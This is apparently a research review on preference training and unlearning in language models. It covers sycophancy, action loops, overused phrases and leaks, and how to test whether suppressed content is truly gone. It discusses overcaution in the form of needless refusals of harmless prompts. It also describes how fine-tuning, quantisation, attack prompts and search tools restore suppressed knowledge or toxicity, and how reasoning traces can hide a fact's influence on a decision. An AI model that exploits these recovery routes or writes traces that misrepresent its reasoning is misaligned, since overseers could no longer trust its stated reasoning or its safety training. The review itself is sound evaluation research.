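A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong, but change its answer when the user provides good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. The paper therefore uses each model's behaviour before training to build pairs for resisting pressure, pairs for accepting evidence, and a joint set with both. For Llama 3.1, there were 336 pairs for resisting pressure and 875 for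 accepting evidence. This is again a single round, so the pairs for accepting evidence would not include mistakes that appear only after the model has learned to resist.

### Repetition

Repetition is the easiest of these habits to detect, because a program can compare a model's output with its earlier output. *DeLoop* (2026) applies this to agents, which act through a sequence of steps and sometimes repeat the same useless action, particularly in long coding tasks. It uses the repeated action as the rejected answer and an action that breaks the loop as the chosen one.

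With Qwen3-8B, one stage of DPO reduced the loop rate to 6.1%. The rate was 65.7% with a penalty on repeated words during sampling, 42.3% with supervised training that gave less weight to loops, and 15.0% with reinforcement learning that penalised looping. DPO's lower loop rate did not bring a higher success rate, which was 25.9% with DPO and 29.0% with the sampling penalty, but DPO used less than a third as many steps.

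Plain DPO also worked better here than DPO with a likelihood term. Without the term, training made the repeated action much less likely and the alternative only slightly less likely. This supports the earlier concern that a likelihood term can leave the rejected answer too likely.

The order of training also mattered. In a separate evaluation, following DPO with supervised fine-tuning on solved tasks raised the loop rate from 6.5% to 29.7%. A final DPO stage lowered it to 2.3%.

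#### Single-token pairs

*Antislop* (2025) trains a model against words and phrases it overuses, such as the name "Elara", by targeting the token that begins each one. A program finds a banned phrase in the model's output and goes back to where the phrase began. The first token of the phrase becomes the rejected choice, and other tokens that would fit the sentence become the chosen ones. Blocking the phrases during sampling also works, but it makes generation 69% to 96% slower because the program has to keep going back, whereas training requires this only once.

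*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic language models, uses the same method to discourage reasoning traces that repeat until they run out of space. The rejected token is the one that starts the loop, and the chosen tokens are alternatives that the model already ranked as plausible at that point. An extra constraint keeps the other token scores close to those of the starting model. Both papers use a dedicated training stage, not repeated rounds.

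Single-token pairs should largely avoid the squeezing effect, because both tokens' probabilities come from the same softmax. They are less suitable for private facts, which a model can reveal in many wordings that begin with different tokens.

### When most flagged answers are innocent

A program can detect exact repetition with few mistakes, but classifiers for hallucinations, unsafe replies or flattery make more, and their mistakes matter most once training has made these outputs rare. Suppose a classifier catches every unwanted output but also flags 5% of acceptable answers. The table shows what it would flag in 10,000 samples.

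| True leak rate | Leaks flagged | Innocent answers flagged | Innocent share of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 350 | 10% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 500 | 98% |

When the model leaks in 30% of its answers, nine out of ten rejected answers contain a leak. When the leak rate falls to 1%, five out of six rejected answers contain no leak, even though the detector's error rates have not changed. The detector would still wrongly flag 5% of the samples from a model that never leaked, so the loop would not run out of pairs and stop.

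Drawing more samples per prompt helps find rare leaks but also produces more false alarms. Among 20 samples at a 1% leak rate, there is an 18% chance of at least one real leak and a 64% chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one answer. A rule that always rejects the most suspicious sample would then often reject a good answer.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistake. For fresh samples, training on every flagged answer lowers $\log Q$, where $Q$ is the total probability of a flag. If the detector flags innocent answers completely at random, then $Q = P + 0.05\,(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a leak, and

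$$\nabla \log Q = \frac{0.95\,\nabla P}{P + 0.05\,(1-P)}$$

At $P = 0.01$ this is about $16\,\nabla P$, compared with $100\,\nabla P$ for a perfect detector. The updates from wrongly flagged answers mostly cancel, so training still moves in the right direction on average, but with about one-sixth the strength and a lot of noise.

But a safety classifier might consistently flag replies that name a danger to explain why the model won't help. If those replies make up the 5%, the errors don't cancel out. Training makes these replies less likely, along with the leaks, and they receive 83% of the downward push. This encourages curt refusals or avoidance of the subject.

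If a second, independent detector also had a 5% false-positive rate and both had to agree, only about 25 of the 9,900 innocent answers would still be flagged. At a 1% leak rate, these would make up 20% of the flagged answers. The real improvement would be smaller, because two classifiers trained on similar data probably share many of their mistakes. Yu and colleagues instead reduce the weight of pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label, since some of these labels will be wrong. That could also reduce the weight of genuine leaks, which are often the answers a model favours most.

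### Needless refusals

Over-correction in safety training is usually refusal of harmless requests. The XSTest benchmark checks for this with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *PolicyAlign* (2026) found that existing safety training methods largely reduced compliance with such prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) found more partial refusals when training gave every preference label the same confidence, and suggests that noisy labels push the model towards ambiguous replies.

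Preference training can target both unsafe replies and needless refusals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses preference pairs in which the rejected answer is an unsafe reply if the prompt is harmful and a needless refusal if it is safe. Five other open models generated those answers, so the data is offline. An iterative version could sample the current model on both kinds of prompts and use its mistakes as the rejected answers. If the model became too cautious in one round, its own needless refusals would then be rejected answers in the next.

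The safe prompts have to resemble the dangerous ones. In unlearning, a retain set about other people can protect much of what a model knows, but questions about cooking won't teach a model to describe a poison's symptoms while refusing to explain how to make it. Similarly, training against hallucination about images needs some questions whose correct answer is "yes", and training against flattery needs some examples in which the user is right.

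## Tests of whether the behaviour is gone or only rarer

Iterative training usually looks successful when a detector finds few unwanted answers among the model's samples. That result covers only the prompts, sampling settings and weights used for the check. The model may still have the fact or the habit and reveal it when one of these changes. Suppression makes an output less likely, whereas removal leaves a model that behaves as if it had never learned the content, even after further training.

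A preference loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, and many different changes to the weights lower the probability of the same answer, so the loss doesn't specifically favour removing the behaviour. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, which describes eight months of small experiments, gives the example of unlearning "Paris" as the continuation of "The capital of France is". Training can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact or by damaging the model's grasp of the word "capital". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes a similar point about NPO, whose loss also falls if training raises the scores of unrelated tokens and leaves the true answer's score unchanged.

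Suppression can also change a model more than forgetting requires. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never learned the content. At the same level of forgetting, NPO and gradient ascent produced models with a KL divergence of about 5 to 7 from the reference model, compared with 2 to 4 for methods that steer a model back towards its earlier behaviour.

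The tests below give the model progressively more help in producing the content.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or translated prompts | Training changed the response only to some wordings | The change extends beyond the training prompts |
| Related facts that imply the removed one | The model can still use the fact, or can guess the answer | The fact no longer supports the kinds of reasoning tested |
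| Brief fine-tuning | The weights kept information, if the model recovers faster than one that never learned the content | The content is hard to restore, or the model is too damaged to learn |
| Search tools or documents | The model will find and repeat the content, whatever its weights contain | The model avoids looking the content up or disclosing it |

### Reworded and translated prompts

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people. The scores measure how much of the true answer's wording the model reproduces, so lower is better.

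| Model | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.7 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
| NPO | 26.5 | 27.5 | 54.8 |
| DPO | 31.5 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

NPO halved the score on direct questions but lowered the score on adversarial prompts by only a tenth. DPO worked on fill-in-the-blank prompts but not at all on direct questions. The size of the gap depends on the model and settings, since NPO lowered the adversarial score much further in experiments by Zaradoukas and colleagues.

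A model can score very low on the original prompts and still show more of the unwanted behaviour on others. On one set of facts, the method in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) scored 0.4 for efficacy and 4.6 for generalisation, which this kind of test usually measures with reworded prompts. NPO scored 17.0 and 18.3.

There is little evidence on translated prompts. In the capital-city example, the progress report found that unlearning in English had very little effect in languages with a different alphabet. An iterative loop that samples only from English prompts could miss leaks in a language such as Korean. Developers can add translated and reworded prompts to the loop, but they need to keep some wordings and languages out of training for the final test.

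### Related facts

A model may fail to give a person's nationality but still correctly name the continent their country is on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such indirect questions, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. One question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France, so the model has to recall the country and then identify its continent.

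The benchmark uses six kinds of indirect question. The next table gives scores on four of them for models trained with NPO. A score of 100 means the model lost all the accuracy it had before unlearning, and 0 means it lost none.

| Question | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 14B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 28.4 | 58.9 |
| Chain of two facts | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.9 |
| Another name for the subject | 59.9 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
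| Ruling out the alternatives | 31.4 | 4.7 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 26.8 | 51.9 | 41.8 |

Questions that required chaining two facts, the kind earlier benchmarks mostly used, gave results close to those for direct questions. Answering by ruling out alternatives was much harder to suppress in all three models.

Some of that resistance is probably guessing. There are only a few continents, and a model can narrow the choice further by ruling some out. If a model originally answered 90% of a set of questions correctly and could guess 40% without knowing the fact, complete removal would score only 56, because accuracy would fall from 90% to 40%. The benchmark can't separate guesses from memory, because there is no version of these models that never saw the facts to compare them with. TOFU would allow that comparison because it uses facts about invented authors.

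Unlearning can also weaken facts that the model should keep. In the progress report, training against "Paris" weakened "Rome" as the capital of Italy about 75% as much as it weakened "Paris". A test with related facts should therefore include some that the model must lose, because they imply the removed fact, and neighbouring ones that it must keep.

### Brief fine-tuning

Another test is to briefly retrain the model and see whether the behaviour returns. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found this substantially more aggressive than prompt attacks. The progress report compared many unlearning methods and found that almost all made the model worse at predicting the forget set, but fine-tuning typically restored its accuracy "almost immediately".

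The interpretation of a relearning test depends on the fine-tuning data. *BLADE* (2026) trains for one epoch on the TOFU forget set itself, and its proposed method does poorly on this test. But the forget set contains the answers, so even a model that never knew them would improve. Fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and testing on others is more informative. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovery on held-out questions. It also compares methods at points where their levels of forgetting were about equal, because recovery is hard to interpret when those levels differ at the start.

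A control run that trains on unrelated data is also useful. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that most common unlearning scores are sensitive to later training unrelated to the forget set.

#### Results for preference-based methods

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested whether toxic language could be recovered after DPO and NPO had reduced it. They also tested their own method, REPO, which trains the model so that its internal representations of toxic and harmless text become indistinguishable. The table gives GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity on prompts from outside the training data. The average was 0.513 before any of this training.

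| Method | After training | After fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples | After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples | With an optimised attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 |

Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples brought back about half of the toxicity that DPO and NPO had removed, and under a third of what REPO had removed. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples had little effect. The toxicity only partly returned in this experiment, although according to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning easily undoes methods like DPO and NPO.

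The attack prompt made the DPO model more toxic than it had been before training, so fine-tuning is not always the stronger test. But the attack also needs the original model, because it searches for a prompt that makes the trained model's internal states resemble the original's.

#### Recovery without new information

Quantisation adds no information to a model, whereas fine-tuning adds some even when the examples don't contain the tested facts. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision to save memory, and if unlearning moved a weight by less than one rounding step, the rounded value can be the same as in the original model. Qian and colleagues found that after NPO, quantisation restored between 82% and 87% of the forgotten answers to direct questions in all three models. Guessing can't plausibly explain so many, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights. The test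 also reflects ordinary use, since people often quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware.

#### When damage looks like removal

A model can also pass the fine-tuning test because it is too damaged to learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous knowledge. The version trained with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed regained little. A pass is therefore evidence of removal only if the model still works normally and can learn other new material at the usual speed.

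#### Comparison with a model that never learned the content

The best measure of recovery is how much faster the unlearned model learns the content than a model that never knew it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared two 100-million-parameter models this way, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. They then trained both on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

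The bilingual model is the clearest evidence that good outputs don't prove removal. It behaved like a model that had never seen the data, which is what most unlearning methods aim for, but its weights still held much of what it had learned.

#### The missing test for CiPO

Li and colleagues report no fine-tuning recovery test for CiPO, and no later paper appears to have run one. The closest follow-up, *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also fine-tunes reasoning models on R-TOFU but does not use CiPO as a baseline. CiPO trains only on outputs, so Lee and colleagues' result gives reason to expect fast recovery.

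With few resources, researchers could fine-tune a CiPO model on the true answers about half of the forgotten authors and test it on the other half, then do the same with a model that never saw any of them. The authors are invented, so a model can infer almost nothing about one from facts about another. If the CiPO model improved more than the other model on the untrained half, its weights must have kept information about those authors.

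The DPO and NPO results above also come from fixed data, so it is unknown whether repeated rounds make recovery harder. Repeated rounds could help by suppressing more wordings of the same fact. But a loop that rejects only leaks stops suppressing the fact once the samples no longer leak it, even if the fact is still in the weights.

The progress report offers a possible way round this. It found that unlearning holds up better under fine-tuning when training repeatedly brings the hidden capability back and then suppresses it again. In a preference loop, developers could briefly fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the removed facts, sample its leaks and use them as rejected answers. Nobody seems to have tried this with preference pairs. The main model would assign those leaks low probability, so the squeezing effect could be a problem.

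### Search tools and documents

A model with access to a search engine can reveal a fact it doesn't remember. Chen and colleagues gave their unlearned models tools such as web search and document retrieval, and measured recall on RWKU and on a benchmark of questions about the Harry Potter books.

| Model | RWKU, no tools | RWKU, with tools | Books, no tools | Books, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
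| Before unlearning | 57.7 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | not reported | not reported |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| NPO, then tool training | not reported | 47.5 | not reported | 15.8 |

NPO's score on RWKU rises by 24 points with tools, but the original model's rises by 17, so most of the increase reflects how useful the tools are. The gap between the two models is a better measure of how much of NPO's effect remains. On RWKU, NPO scores 13.1 points below the original model without tools, but only 6.0 points below it with them. On the books, the gap shrinks from 28.2 points to 13.5. DPO's smaller gap on RWKU hardly changes.

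This test measures whether the model tends to find and repeat the content. A failure is not evidence that the fact is still stored in the weights, since a model that never learned it could also look it up.

The tool training in the last row is a form of on-policy reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times in a simulated environment, and a language model judges the whole attempt, including the searches. The model gains 1 point for a safe refusal, loses 0.5 for a suspicious search even if it finds nothing, and loses 2 for revealing the answer. The training undid most of the increase from tools, but NPO's score for questions about related people fell from 60.6 to 55.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may not carry over to all the tools other developers might connect.

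If one company controls both the model and its tools, filtering the search results is probably simpler than training the model. Training matters more when the company releases the weights and other people choose the tools.

### Hidden influence behind a clean reasoning trace

Training against visible mentions can teach a reasoning model to stop writing a fact down while the fact still affects its answer. Suppose a model learns that a job applicant has an illness, and developers reject every trace that mentions it. The model could still recommend against hiring the applicant because of the illness, without mentioning it in the trace or the answer.

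The evidence so far shows only that reasoning traces and answers can change separately. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on refusals removed most correct answers, but the traces still leaked. Yan and colleagues trained a model with a baseline they call preference optimisation, then scored how closely its traces and answers each resembled a refusal. The two scores were only weakly related, and they conclude that this training changes the final answer without teaching the model to reason towards it.

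None of these experiments measures hidden influence directly. There is a specific reason to look for it in CiPO models, because CiPO produces its counterfactual traces by giving the model the answer and prompting it to reason as if it didn't know. Training on these traces teaches the model to write convincing reasoning for a predetermined answer, so a clean trace from a CiPO model is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

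A better test uses decisions that the fact would change. For the job applicant, researchers could sample many recommendations from the trained model and from a model that never learned about the illness. If the trained model rejects the applicant significantly more often, the illness still affects its recommendations, even if no trace mentions it.

### When rarity is enough

For many purposes, developers only need to suppress the behaviour. If training cuts false image descriptions from 30% of answers to 1%, users benefit whatever remains in the weights. The same can hold for privacy when a company keeps the weights to itself, limits how often anyone can query the model and checks the answers for leaks. Leak@k is then the relevant test, because it measures the leak rate over many samples of ordinary and adversarial prompts.

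A version of this argument appears in the comments under the progress report, where one commenter asks why developers who want a model that never tries harmful actions shouldn't just use ordinary preference training, since that goal concerns behaviour and not stored information. The reply was that suppression would be enough if it were robust, but that later changes to the model are likely to disrupt it.

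The evidence is mixed on whether further training on harmless data brings the behaviour back. Training on a thousand harmless examples barely affected the toxicity results above, but in experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, further training on harmless instructions undid most of the safety gain in two of three models. A company that keeps updating a model should therefore repeat its leak tests after every update.

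Making the behaviour rarer is not enough if the weights are public and the content is dangerous or very sensitive, because anyone can then fine-tune or quantise the model, which could bring the behaviour back.

### Distillation into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a stronger remedy. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers first unlearn the content in the original model, then train a student with random starting weights to imitate it. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without the information hidden in the teacher's weights. In the language experiment, a fresh student that imitated the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Students of unlearned teachers also resisted relearning much better than the teachers themselves.

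Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, scaled by $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

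The results were less clear on a realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

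Distillation also depends on the earlier unlearning. The student learns the teacher's whole output distribution, so it could copy a leak that the teacher still produces once in a hundred answers. An iterative loop that makes leaks very rare might therefore be a good first step. Lee and colleagues used three other unlearning methods for their teachers, so nobody has yet shown how well distillation works after preference training.
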